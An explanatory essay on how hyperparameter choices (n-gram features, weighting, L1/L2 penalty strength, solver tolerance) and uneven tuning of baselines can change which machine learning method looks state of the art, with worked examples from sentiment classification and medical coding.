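# Why hyperparameter choice can determine which machine learning method looks state of the art

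## What are hyperparameters, and how do papers decide which method is best?

A hyperparameter is a setting that a person or a search program chooses before training begins, whereas a parameter is a number that training adjusts. For example, logistic regression, a simple classifier, can sort product reviews into positive and negative by adding up a weight for every word in the review. The weights are parameters, and training sets them using labelled examples. The hyperparameters include whether the classifier counts only single words or pairs of words too, how heavily training penalises large weights, and how early the solver may stop.

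A model usually has far more parameters than hyperparameters. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tuned 14 hyperparameters of a small language model with about 50 million parameters. These included the number of layers, the batch size (how much text each training step uses) and several learning rates (how far each step moves the parameters). A bad choice can make training fail. Of the settings they drew at random, 56% ran out of memory.

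A configuration is one complete assignment of values to all the hyperparameters. A method is a learning procedure together with all its possible configurations, so logistic regression on word counts is one method with many configurations. A published score comes from a single configuration, but people use it to rank methods.

### Tuning as a loop around training

Comparing configurations requires data that was not used in training, so researchers split their examples into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set, choose between configurations on the validation set, and compute the final score on the test set.

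Here, λ is a configuration and f(λ) is the validation score that a method reaches after training with λ. Higher is better, though much of the literature defines f as an error and minimises it. Nobody has a formula for f, so a researcher who wants its value for one configuration has to run a whole training job and evaluate the result, which is called a trial. Tuning means running trials with configurations λ₁ to λₙ and keeping the one with the highest f. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, describe this as a double loop. The inner loop trains the model, adjusting its parameters while λ stays fixed, and the outer loop changes λ.

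Hyperparameters should not all be chosen by minimising the training objective. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) use the penalty on large weights as an example in their monograph *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*. Training minimises the error on the training set plus the penalty. If training also set the penalty's strength, the result would be the smallest value allowed, whatever the data, because any penalty makes the total larger. But the penalty is meant to stop the model from fitting quirks of the training set, and only fresh data can show whether it does.

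Papers use a separate test set for the same reason. The best of many validation scores overstates performance, because part of its lead is luck on those particular examples. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, describe the standard practice as finding the trial with the best validation score and reporting that trial's test score. They add that when several configurations nearly tie on validation, a slightly different choice would have produced a different test score.

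Some papers tune directly on the test set. In *Big Claims, Small Margins*, Podstawski (2026) read the released code of recent work that applies language models to networks of linked texts, such as papers that cite each other, and found one method whose code chose its learning rate and another setting by test accuracy. When Podstawski reproduced that selection step for three simpler models, their accuracy rose by 0.30 percentage points on average and by 0.91 at most. This inflates accuracy, but only slightly compared with some of the gaps below.

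The search space is the set of hyperparameters someone tunes and the range of values they allow for each. How they pick configurations to try from that space is a separate choice, and there are three common ways to do it.

Grid search takes a short list of values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. Even two values for each of the 14 hyperparameters above would require 16,384 trials. At the five minutes Ferreira and colleagues allowed per trial, that would take 57 days on one processor.

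Random search draws each configuration at random from the search space. Bergstra and Bengio found that it usually makes better use of computing time than grid search, because only a few hyperparameters matter much on a given dataset, and which ones matter varies between datasets. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a nine-trial grid with three values of each tests three values of the important one, while nine random trials test nine.

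Bayesian optimisation uses the results of past trials to choose the next one. It fits a fast statistical model to those results to predict a score, with an uncertainty, for every untried configuration. It then tries a configuration whose predicted score is promising or whose uncertainty is large. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, offered this method as a replacement for what they called the "black art" of tuning by hand.

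Language-model agents now do this work too, and the evidence on how well they do it is mixed. In March 2026, Ferreira and colleagues found that classical search methods did better than agents when all of them were restricted to the same 14-hyperparameter space. In October, *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite on different tuning tasks. An agent reached a normalised score of 0.554, against 0.432 for a standard form of Bayesian optimisation and 0.273 for random search. Both results can be right, because the models and tasks differ. When a paper compares methods, an equal tuning budget (the number of trials, or the computing time) doesn't guarantee equally good tuning, because the result also depends on who or what did the searching.

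### Where the numbers in a results table come from

A paper that proposes a new method nearly always has a table that compares the method with baselines, the existing methods it is meant to improve on. If the new method has the best score so far on that task and dataset, it is the new state of the art.

The scores in such a table often come from different procedures. The authors tune their own method on the dataset in question, but for the baselines they frequently copy a score from an earlier paper or rerun the old method with settings that someone else chose for other data. Copying is reasonable, because it saves computing time and avoids suspicion that the authors botched the rerun. But either way, the new method has had an outer loop of tuning and the baselines may not have.

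*Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) checks this fairly directly for image classification with small datasets by comparing published scores with fresh runs in similar setups. The freshly tuned baseline beat the published baselines by large margins, while the fresh and published scores for the proposed methods were much closer. This is what we would expect if authors tune the methods they propose but run the baseline on default settings, which in this case came from work on large datasets.

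Papers rarely report enough for a reader to check how the baselines were tuned. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) audited papers on predicting where bugs will occur in code. Of these, 73% discuss tuning their own model, but none report the best hyperparameters for the baselines, and 94% don't give the ranges searched for the baselines. The audit concedes that missing documentation doesn't prove the work wasn't done, though it would be odd for so many researchers to tune their baselines and never mention the result.

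Copied numbers can be just as hard to spot. In one 2026 paper that Podstawski examined, all 32 baseline scores in a block of the main table were identical to those in an earlier paper, and Podstawski found no statement that they came from there. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a technique for datasets in which one class is rare, found similar reuse. Copying can do harm because a method's score can differ between papers. Podstawski found that the reported accuracy of a method called GraphGPT was 94.23% in one paper and 81.76% in another, on the same split of the same dataset. The papers don't establish that the two configurations matched.

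A clear example comes from medical coding, the task of assigning standard diagnosis codes to hospital records. In *Parameter Selection*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) traced a chain of papers back to a 2018 comparison of two neural networks by Mullenbach and colleagues. One was a plain convolutional network (CNN). The other, CAML, added an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each part of a document. Mullenbach and colleagues tuned both networks on a dataset with 8,922 codes, then reused those settings on a smaller version with only the 50 most frequent codes. CAML did worse than CNN on the smaller version, and they wrote that tuning would probably fix this.

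The 50-code version became a popular benchmark. Later papers copied the two untuned scores into their tables and beat them, but apparently nobody ran the search until Liu and colleagues did. It raised CAML's macro-F1 (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common codes equal weight) from 0.532 to about 0.635. That put CAML ahead of CNN, and only two of the eleven later results they list with a macro-F1 score are higher.

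### The arithmetic of unequal tuning

A little algebra covers all of these cases. Let A* be the best score that method A could reach with full tuning, and let r_A be its tuning shortfall, the amount by which the score in the paper falls below A*. Define B* and r_B in the same way for method B. The table then contains A* − r_A and B* − r_B, and the difference between them is

reported gap = (A* − B*) + r_B − r_A

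The first term is what readers want to know. The other two depend on how much effort went into each row.

Suppose A is the new method, with A* = 90 and a shortfall of only 0.5 because the researchers tuned it carefully. B is the baseline, with B* = 91 and a shortfall of 3 because they took its settings from elsewhere. The table then shows A at 89.5 and B at 88, so the worse method leads by 1.5 points even though both scores were measured accurately.

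Only the difference between the shortfalls affects the comparison. If both methods were 3 points short, their order and the gap between them would still be correct. The order flips only if B's shortfall exceeds A's by more than B's true advantage, so a flip is more likely when the methods are close. The error can also work against a new method. If the new method is under-tuned, it will look less useful than it is, and its authors may never publish it.

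The medical-coding numbers fit the formula well, if the scores after Liu and colleagues' search stand in for the best attainable ones:

| Method | Published macro-F1 | After tuning | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.576 | 0.606 | 0.030 |
| CAML | 0.532 | 0.635 | 0.103 |

CNN's true lead over CAML is −0.029. Add CAML's shortfall of 0.103, subtract CNN's 0.030, and the result is the published lead of 0.044. (With the original settings Liu and colleagues got 0.585 and 0.532, so differences in code or hardware explain a little of CNN's gain and none of CAML's.)

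Nobody observes A*, because no search is exhaustive. But a reader can sometimes get a lower bound on the shortfall. If another paper reports a better score for the same method on the same data, the shortfall is at least the difference between the two scores, apart from noise. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, looked for such cases in 885 papers on learning from graphs and found that 67.1% had at least one result significantly below a value already on record for the same method.

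A* also depends on the search space, since the best attainable score may rise when more hyperparameters can vary or a range is wider. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) treats the tuning procedure as an inseparable part of the method, so "A is better than B" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how each is tuned. That seems right, and the formula still works if A* is the best score within a stated search space.

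### Two readings of a general claim

Franceschi and colleagues write that hyperparameters "may actually determine what constitutes the state-of-the-art". Their opening example is a 2015 study in which tuned logistic regression came close to the neural networks of its day. Their monograph also describes an arguably starker case from 2012. Snoek and colleagues took an existing image-recognition network, which held the record at the time with hand-picked settings, and used Bayesian optimisation to choose the settings instead. Test error fell by 3%, setting a new record without a new method.

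The weak form of this claim is that some published rankings result from uneven tuning and would change if every method were tuned with the same care. It is easy to confuse this with the much stronger claim that published rankings are no evidence of which method is better.

Examples are enough to support the weak reading, and the medical-coding case is one. Cooper and colleagues add that even honest, competent researchers can find either of two methods better, depending on which region of hyperparameter settings they search. Significance tests don't solve this problem, because they measure the noise around the configurations the researchers chose.

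The strong reading makes a much larger claim, that differences in shortfall outweigh the true differences between methods almost everywhere. Podstawski's results count against it. Podstawski gave each of four baselines that need little compute 50 trials per tuning run, and compared them with the best published language-model result on the same splits. The strongest baseline beat that result or came within 3 points of it on 15 of 24 tasks, so many of the margins were small. But the published result was still significantly higher on 12 of the 22 tasks where a significance test was possible, and on one dataset of Reddit posts the gap was about 11 points. For shortfall to explain that whole gap, the baseline's would have to be about 11 points larger than its rival's, even after a search that had presumably removed most of it. In the medical-coding case, where nobody had tuned either method on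 the 50-code data, the difference in shortfalls was only about 7 points.

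## Why do feature settings, regularisation and solver tolerance change a text classifier's accuracy?

A tuning shortfall comes from particular settings, and for logistic regression on reviews a reader can work out by hand what each one does.

### Turning a review into numbers

The classifier takes each review as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per feature. In the simplest version, called bag of words, each distinct word in the training reviews is a feature, and word order is ignored.

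Take two invented reviews. The positive one is "good film, good cast" and the negative one is "the film is not good". They contain six different words between them, so each review becomes six numbers. There are three common weighting schemes for filling them in:

| Weighting | Review | cast | film | good | is | not | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term frequency | positive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
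| Term frequency | negative | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Binary | positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary | negative | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tf-idf | positive | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tf-idf | negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Term frequency is the number of times a word occurs in a review. Binary weighting records only whether it occurs. Tf-idf multiplies the term frequency by ln(N/n), where N is the number of reviews and n is the number that contain the word, so that common words count for less. Here "film" and "good" occur in both reviews, so their multiplier is ln(2/2) = 0. In a real collection, "good" would have a low weight but not zero, because some reviews don't use it.

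Logistic regression predicts "positive" if the weighted feature values add up to more than a threshold. With single words as features, it can't handle negation properly. Suppose we want "good" and "not bad" to come out positive, and "bad" and "not good" to come out negative. Getting "good" and "bad" right requires a higher weight for "good" than for "bad". But "not" adds the same amount to both scores, so "not good" still scores higher than "not bad". No weights can therefore classify all four correctly.

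An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a bigram is a run of two. Adding bigrams to the features gives "not good" an entry and a weight of its own. If we ignore punctuation, the two reviews add seven bigrams to the six words:

| Review | good film | film good | good cast | the film | film is | is not | not good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

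Each bigram occurs once, in one review, so term frequency and binary weighting both give it a value of 1, while tf-idf gives it 0.69.

Some researchers also delete stop words, very common words such as "the" and "is", before they build the vectors. Some stop lists include "not". Without "the", "is" and "not", only the entries for "cast", "film" and "good" remain. Term frequency then gives (1, 1, 2) for the positive review and (0, 1, 1) for the negative one, while binary weighting gives (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Under tf-idf, the negative review is all zeros. Adding bigrams doesn't change this, because the negative review's only remaining bigram, "film good", also appears in the positive review.

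### Feature choices that changed the winner

In *Thumbs up?*, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002) compared three classifiers on 1,400 film reviews, half of them positive. They used three-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into three parts, testing on each part after training on the other two, and averaging the scores.

All three classifiers use the same features but fit their weights differently. Naive Bayes estimates how often each word occurs in positive and in negative reviews, and combines these estimates as if words occurred independently of one another. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Maximum entropy classification is logistic regression under another name. These are the accuracies, in percent:

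| Features | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | SVM | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, by frequency | 78.7 | not run | 72.8 | Naive Bayes |
| Words, by presence | 81.0 | 80.4 | 82.9 | SVM |
| Words and bigrams | 80.6 | 80.8 | 82.7 | SVM |
| Bigrams only | 77.3 | 77.4 | 77.1 | Maximum entropy |
| Words with part of speech | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.9 | SVM |
| Adjectives only | 77.0 | 77.7 | 75.1 | Maximum entropy |
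| 2,633 most frequent words | 80.3 | 81.0 | 81.4 | SVM |
| Words with position in review | 81.0 | 80.1 | 81.6 | SVM |

Each classifier comes first at least once. The biggest change is between the first two rows, which differ only in whether the vectors hold word counts or ones and zeros marking each word's presence. Naive Bayes leads by 5.9 points with counts, but the SVM leads by 1.9 points with presence, which all later rows also use.

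Most of the other reorderings are weak evidence. Five of the eight leads are under one point. At 80% accuracy on 1,400 reviews, the standard error of a single score is about 1.1 points, and maximum entropy's lead on bigrams is one or two reviews. Pang and colleagues say that the differences between the classifiers "aren't very large". The SVM's ten-point gain from dropping word counts is much too big to be this kind of noise, but the change in features may not explain all of it. Pang and colleagues ran the SVM with its default settings throughout, and a different penalty might have recovered some of the accuracy it lost on word counts.

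They also tried to handle negation directly by tagging every word between a negation such as "not" and the next punctuation mark. Removing the tag made almost no difference to accuracy, and adding bigrams didn't help either. So the "not good" problem, though real, may not change many classifications in long reviews, which give the classifier hundreds of other words to use.

Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, got a different answer on bigrams. They compared naive Bayes with a linear SVM on short snippets and on full-length reviews, using binary features. Accuracies are again in percent, and the last column is their estimate of the largest difference that a result would need for statistical significance:

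| Dataset | Average words | Naive Bayes, words | Naive Bayes, with bigrams | SVM, words | SVM, with bigrams | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA (opinion phrases) | 3 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 86.1 | 86.7 | 0.8 |
| CR (customer reviews) | 20 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 80.8 | 1.3 |
| RT-s (film review sentences) | 21 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 76.2 | 77.7 | 0.8 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 83.55 | 86.59 | 86.95 | 89.16 | 0.4 |
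| RT-2k (film reviews) | 787 | 83.45 | 85.85 | 86.25 | 87.40 | 1.5 |

Bigrams raised accuracy in all ten comparisons, and seven of the gains exceed the threshold. Results were mixed for sorting newsgroup posts by topic. For example, the SVM's accuracy at distinguishing baseball posts from cryptography posts fell from 98.3% to 97.7%. Wang and Manning suggest that a single keyword often gives away a topic, while sentiment depends more on modified words.

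It isn't clear why bigrams helped here but not in the 2002 experiments. Dataset size doesn't seem to be enough to explain it. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews and Pang and colleagues had only 1,400, but naive Bayes also gained 2.4 points from bigrams on RT-2k, which is not much larger than their dataset. Pang and colleagues kept only the 16,165 most frequent bigrams, and this cap may explain the difference. If so, one feature setting determined whether another improved accuracy.

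Text length also affects which method is more accurate. The SVM clearly beat naive Bayes on full-length reviews, while naive Bayes clearly beat the SVM on the short reviews in RT-s. A long review may contain many words that carry the same information, and naive Bayes treats each as independent evidence, which lowers its accuracy more on long texts. Wang and Manning write that naive Bayes beat the SVM on every snippet dataset except MPQA, but their table shows a second exception in the customer reviews, where naive Bayes leads by 0.8 with words alone and trails by 0.8 when bigrams are added. Neither difference reaches the threshold of 1.3, so the safest reading is a tie.

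These choices also affected comparisons with more elaborate methods. On RT-s, the best published recursive autoencoder, a neural network that builds up a representation of a sentence phrase by phrase, scored 77.7%. An SVM using single words scored 1.5 points lower, the same SVM with bigrams matched it, and naive Bayes with bigrams scored 1.3 points higher. A researcher who used the single-word SVM as the baseline would have reported an improvement from the neural network that disappears when the baseline includes bigrams. A follow-up note on Stanford NLP's project page, *Baselines and Bigrams*, mentions at least two more papers from 2012 whose results on these datasets were no better than those of a linear classifier with bigrams.

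The effect of longer n-grams is less clear. Wang and Manning found that trigrams slightly reduced accuracy. Their strongest method was an SVM trained on features rescaled using naive Bayes. A reimplementation by the GitHub user mesnilgr reached 91.55% on IMDB with bigrams and 91.82% with trigrams, a gain that is also below the threshold.

### Penalising large weights

Every extra n-gram adds a weight, and text classifiers often have more weights than training examples. IMDB, for example, has about 392,000 features for its 25,000 training reviews. If a word occurs in only one training review and that review is positive, raising the word's weight always improves the prediction for that review and doesn't change the prediction for any other training review. Without a penalty, training would keep raising the weight on the evidence of that one review.

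To write the penalty down, let xᵢ be the vector of review i, let yᵢ be +1 if the review is positive and −1 if it is negative, and let w be the list of weights. The loss on one review is log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)), which is close to zero when the score w·xᵢ is large and has the right sign. Logistic regression with a squared L2 penalty minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + (α/2) Σⱼ wⱼ²

and with an L1 penalty it minimises

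Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + α Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The number α is the penalty strength. A larger α gives smaller weights, which follow the training data less closely.

L2 regularisation shrinks weights, while L1 also sets many of them to exactly zero. For example, a simplified loss for a single weight w, ½(w − v)², is lowest at w = v when there is no penalty. Adding the L2 penalty ½αw² changes the best weight to v/(1 + α). Adding the L1 penalty α|w| instead moves the best weight from v towards zero by α, stopping at zero if v is within α of it. With α = 1, unpenalised weights of 3 and 0.5 become 1.5 and 0.25 under L2, but 2 and 0 under L1.

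L1 regularisation can set a weight to exactly zero, while L2 usually leaves it slightly off zero, because their penalties have different slopes near zero. The squared L2 penalty has slope αw, which approaches zero as the weight w shrinks, so even weak evidence keeps the weight from reaching zero. The L1 penalty has slope α however small the weight is, so the weight stays at zero unless moving it would reduce the loss at a rate greater than α. In logistic regression with binary features, one review contributes less than 1 to the slope of the loss. At α = 1, L1 therefore always gives a weight of zero to a word that occurs in only one training review.

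L1 therefore produces a smaller model, but usually not a more accurate one. For this reason, the guide in the appendix of *LIBLINEAR* (Fan, Chang and colleagues, 2008), a paper on a widely used library for training linear classifiers, recommends trying L2 first.

A trap for anyone comparing papers is that LIBLINEAR doesn't use α. Its setting C multiplies the loss instead of the penalty:

½ Σⱼ wⱼ² + C Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ))

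Dividing by C gives the earlier formula with α = 1/C, so a large C means a weak penalty. If a paper reports a "regularisation strength" of 100 without stating the convention, the number could mean a very strong penalty or a very weak one. The effect of a given C also depends on the size of the dataset, because the loss is a sum over reviews and grows relative to the penalty as the number of reviews increases.

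Fan and colleagues show how accuracy changes with C for a linear SVM that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. At C = 2⁻¹⁵, the strongest penalty they tried, cross-validation accuracy was 69.1%. It peaked at 84.7% with C = 1 and was still 83.8% at C = 1,024. On this dataset, accuracy fell much more when the penalty was far too strong (over 15 points) than when it was far too weak (under one point). The best value was also the library's default, so leaving C untuned would not have reduced accuracy here.

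### Stopping the solver

No formula gives the weights that minimise these objectives, so a program called a solver starts from a guess, usually all zeros, and improves it step by step until it meets a stopping rule set by the convergence tolerance. The rule uses the gradient, the list of the objective's slopes, which are all zero at the minimum. According to LIBLINEAR's *README*, the standard solver for L2-penalised logistic regression stops when the gradient's length falls below the tolerance times its starting length. This threshold is lower still if one class is rarer than the other. Training ends much sooner with a tolerance of 0.1 than with one of 0.0001.

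Stopping early can act like a penalty. The weights start at zero and tend to grow during training, so a solver that stops early leaves them smaller. In the one-weight example, if gradient descent starts at zero and covers a tenth of the remaining distance to v at each step, the weight after 10 steps is 0.65v, the same as an L2 penalty with α = 0.54 would give. After 50 steps it is 0.995v, which corresponds to α = 0.005. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the general result for linear regression, where stopping early is equivalent to a quadratic penalty that depends on the data and fades as training continues.

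Early stopping matches an L2 penalty less closely in logistic regression. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared the weights along the path of gradient descent with the weights produced by L2 penalties of different strengths. They proved that the two sets of weights can be paired so that their lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and their directions by at most 45 degrees. Within those bounds, the two can still make quite different predictions. Early stopping can also do worse than a penalty. For linear regression with many features, Stark and Steinberger (2025) showed in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* that a well-chosen L2 penalty can come close to the best achievable error, while early stopping alone does so only in degenerate cases.

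These results all concern gradient descent. LIBLINEAR's standard solver for logistic regression uses Newton's method, which also accounts for curvature and would reach the minimum of the one-weight example in a single step. The objective it minimises already includes an explicit penalty. So the theory shows that tolerance could matter, but not how much it matters in this case.

The measured effects of solver tolerance are small. Fan and colleagues ran their newsgroup experiment at the default tolerance and again at 0.0001. The accuracies were 84.74% and 84.73% respectively at C = 1, and 83.84% and 83.64% at C = 1,024. The looser default tolerance did slightly better where the penalty was weakest, as we would expect if stopping early acts as a penalty. But the gap is only 0.2 points, and the two runs began their searches at different values of C, which may have affected the results.

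*Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) measures how much the error rate changes when one setting stays at a fixed default while a random search tunes the rest. For an SVM with a curved boundary on 59 datasets, fixing the tolerance changed the error rate by −0.01 percentage points on average, so tuning it gave no benefit. Fixing gamma, which controls how curved the boundary can be, raised the error rate by 1.8 points. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (van Rijn and Hutter, 2017) likewise found that gamma and C mattered significantly more than the SVM's other settings, including tolerance, over 100 datasets.

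Logistic regression on text provides some indirect evidence that solver tolerance has little effect on accuracy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent (v.2)*, a benchmark page for news classification, lists four solvers that minimise the same objective in different ways. Their training times range from 4 to 33 seconds, but their test errors are all 5.13% or 5.14%. Nobody seems to have published a test of tolerance alone for logistic regression on sentiment data. Unless such a test shows a much larger effect, tolerance probably explains little of the accuracy lost to poor tuning, as long as it is tight enough for training to get most of the way to the minimum.

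### Settings that depend on each other

The best value of one setting can depend on the others. Yogatama and Smith (2015), in *Bayesian Optimization of Text Representations*, note that longer n-grams produce more features, which require stronger regularisation and more training iterations. Many of the new features are rare, and a penalty that was adequate for single words may let the classifier use too many of them to fit noise.

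Invented numbers show how this can defeat someone who tunes one setting at a time:

| Features | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 86 | 85 |
| Words and bigrams | 85 | 89 |

A researcher who starts with single words and a weak penalty gets 86% accuracy. Strengthening the penalty lowers this to 85%, so the researcher returns to the weak one. Adding bigrams also lowers accuracy to 85%, so the researcher removes them. The researcher stops at 86% without trying bigrams and the stronger penalty together, which would have given 89%.

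People often scale each document's vector to length 1, which changes the effect of the penalty even if C stays the same. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a post with 29 different words has 29 ones under binary weighting, and scaling turns each of them into 1/√29, or about 0.186. If every document were like this one, the classifier's weights would have to be √29 times larger to give the same scores as before, and the squared L2 penalty on them would be 29 times larger. Scaling would therefore have the same effect as making the penalty 29 times stronger. It also complicates Yogatama and Smith's rule, because adding bigrams to scaled vectors makes every entry smaller. That already strengthens the penalty in effect, so it is hard to predict whether C should go up or down.

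Fan and colleagues' comparison of weighting schemes mixes several of these effects. Their SVM reached 80.4% on the newsgroup data with raw word counts and 84.7% with scaled binary vectors. C was at its default both times, so the effective penalty changed along with the features. The solver also hit its iteration limit repeatedly on the raw counts, so some of the training ended before it met the tolerance. The two configurations do differ by 4.3 points, but that gap doesn't measure how much better binary features are when each scheme has its own best C and enough iterations to converge.

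Interactions between settings matter more for some models than for others. Van Rijn and Hutter split the variation in an SVM's accuracy into the part that each setting explains alone and the part that depends on combinations of settings. For one type of SVM, the interaction between gamma and C explained more of the variation than C did alone, so tuning only C would have missed a lot. Interactions mattered less in *Tunability* (2018) for linear models with a mixture of L1 and L2 penalties on tabular data. Starting from good defaults, tuning only the mixture improved the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) by 0.005, and tuning only the penalty strength improved it by 0.007. Tuning both improved it by 0.010, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains, so a joint search had little to add.

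A researcher rarely knows beforehand which of these cases a new dataset will resemble. Searching the settings jointly avoids guessing. Yogatama and Smith did this for logistic regression, searching over n-gram lengths, weighting, stop words, penalty type, penalty strength and solver tolerance together.

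## How close did tuned logistic regression come to neural networks on sentiment data?

Yogatama and Smith wanted to know how well a simple linear classifier could do if a program chose its settings. They trained it with the LIBLINEAR library and searched over seven hyperparameters:

| Hyperparameter | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Shortest n-gram | 1, 2 or 3 words |
| Longest n-gram | from the shortest up to 3 words |
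| Weighting | term frequency, tf-idf or binary |
| Remove stop words | yes or no |
| Penalty type | L1 or L2 |
| Penalty strength | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ |
| Convergence tolerance | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ |

The first five rows allow 72 combinations: six n-gram ranges, three weightings, two stop-word options and two penalties. Each can take any strength and tolerance within the last two ranges. Yogatama and Smith ran only 30 trials per dataset, so most of the 72 combinations went untested on any given dataset.

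### Thirty trials per dataset

A tree-structured Parzen estimator, a form of Bayesian optimisation, selected the trials. It compares the settings of the best trials so far with those of the rest, rather than predicting a score for each configuration directly.

Suppose the best 15% of past trials count as good. Let g(λ) be the estimated density of configuration λ among the good trials, and b(λ) its density among the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that λ is good is

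0.15 g(λ) / (0.15 g(λ) + 0.85 b(λ))

This rises with the ratio g(λ)/b(λ). The program draws many candidates from g and runs the one with the highest ratio.

Suppose that after 20 trials, all three good trials and five of the other 17 used binary weighting. Adding one to every count, so that no option gets a probability of zero, gives binary weighting a share of 4/6 among the good trials and 6/20 among the rest, a ratio of 2.2. If none of the good trials and six of the others used tf-idf, its ratio is 0.48. The next trial will therefore probably use binary weighting, but it could still use tf-idf.

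For continuous settings such as penalty strength, the estimator puts a bell curve around each value already tried. "Tree-structured" means that some settings depend on others, as the longest n-gram does on the shortest. Apart from these dependencies, the estimator multiplies the probabilities of the separate settings, so it cannot directly represent a case where a strong penalty helps only when bigrams are present.

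Yogatama and Smith tuned on development (validation) data and reported test accuracy for eight tasks. Three involve reviews: electronics reviews from Amazon, film reviews from IMDB, and single sentences from film reviews in the Stanford sentiment treebank. A fourth is to predict a speaker's vote from speeches in the US Congress, and the other four sort newsgroup posts by topic. The search chose these configurations:

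| Task | Test examples | Accuracy | N-grams | Weighting | Stop words | Penalty | Strength | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon electronics | 25,000 | 91.56 | 1–3 | binary | kept | L2 | 120 | 0.022 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 90.85 | 1–2 | binary | kept | L2 | 147 | 0.019 |
| Stanford sentiment | 1,821 | 82.43 | 1–2 | tf-idf | kept | L2 | 10 | 0.098 |
| Congress votes | 411 | 78.59 | 2 | binary | kept | L2 | 121 | 0.012 |
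| 20 newsgroups | 7,532 | 87.84 | 1–2 | binary | kept | L2 | 16 | 0.008 |
| Four science groups | 1,579 | 95.82 | 1–2 | binary | kept | L2 | 142 | 0.007 |
| Atheism or religion | 570 | 86.32 | 1–2 | binary | removed | L1 | 41 | 0.011 |
| Two computing groups | 784 | 92.09 | 1 | binary | removed | L2 | 91 | 0.014 |

Yogatama and Smith conclude that every task has its own best choices. I am inclined to discount that for the smaller tasks. The Congress development set has only 113 speech segments, so each validation score has a standard error of almost 4 points, and bigrams alone could easily have come out best by chance. Amazon and IMDB each have 5,000 development reviews, and the search chose nearly the same configuration for both, apart from trigrams.

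The paper doesn't define "strength", but it is almost certainly LIBLINEAR's C, where a larger number means a weaker penalty. The atheism-or-religion task has only 686 training posts. If its strength of 41 were an L1 penalty of α = 41, every weight would stay at zero unless some word or bigram appeared in at least 83 more posts of one class than of the other. Hardly any would after stop words are removed, so 86% accuracy would be very hard to explain.

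### The published comparison

The strongest competing results on the two large review datasets came from the convolutional neural networks (CNNs) in *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Johnson and Zhang, 2014). These networks slide a three-word window along a review. Each of 1,000 units scores every window and keeps the highest score, and a linear classifier combines the results. The sequential version uses word order within the window, while the bag-of-words version ignores it. An n-gram classifier learns nothing about a phrase that is missing from its training data, but the sequential network can recognise an unseen phrase such as "am entirely satisfied" from similar phrases it was trained on.

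These are the accuracies in Yogatama and Smith's first version, posted in March 2015:

| Method | Amazon | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SVM | 90.70 | 89.83 | 79.4 |
| Best feed-forward network | 91.24 | 90.31 | not listed |
| Tuned logistic regression | 91.56 | 90.85 | 82.4 |
| Bag-of-words CNN | 91.58 | 91.03 | not listed |
| Leader | 92.22 (sequential CNN) | 91.26 (sequential CNN) | 87.8 (paragraph vector) |
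| Share of SVM-to-leader gap closed | 57% | 71% | 36% |

The last row shows logistic regression's lead over the SVM as a fraction of the best method's lead over the SVM, which is 0.86/1.52 for Amazon. On the Stanford data, logistic regression also tied with a recursive neural network, which combines word vectors along the sentence's grammatical structure. A more complex version, the recursive neural tensor network, scored 85.4%.

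The share of the gap closed on the Stanford data depends heavily on using the SVM as the starting point. Naive Bayes, another linear classifier, scored 81.8% in the same table. *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (Le and Mikolov, 2014) also lists naive Bayes with bigrams at 83.1% accuracy (a 16.9% error rate). That is higher than the accuracy of the tuned logistic regression, so the search closed none of the gap when measured from the best linear baseline already published.

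Comparing two logistic regressions shows the effect of settings more directly. On the 20-newsgroups task, an earlier logistic regression with n-grams of up to five words scored 82.80%, while Yogatama and Smith's tuned version reached 87.84%. If both studies prepared the posts in the same way, better tuning would have raised the earlier score by at least 5 points. On IMDB, the two models differed by only 0.25 points.

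### Which differences exceed sampling error?

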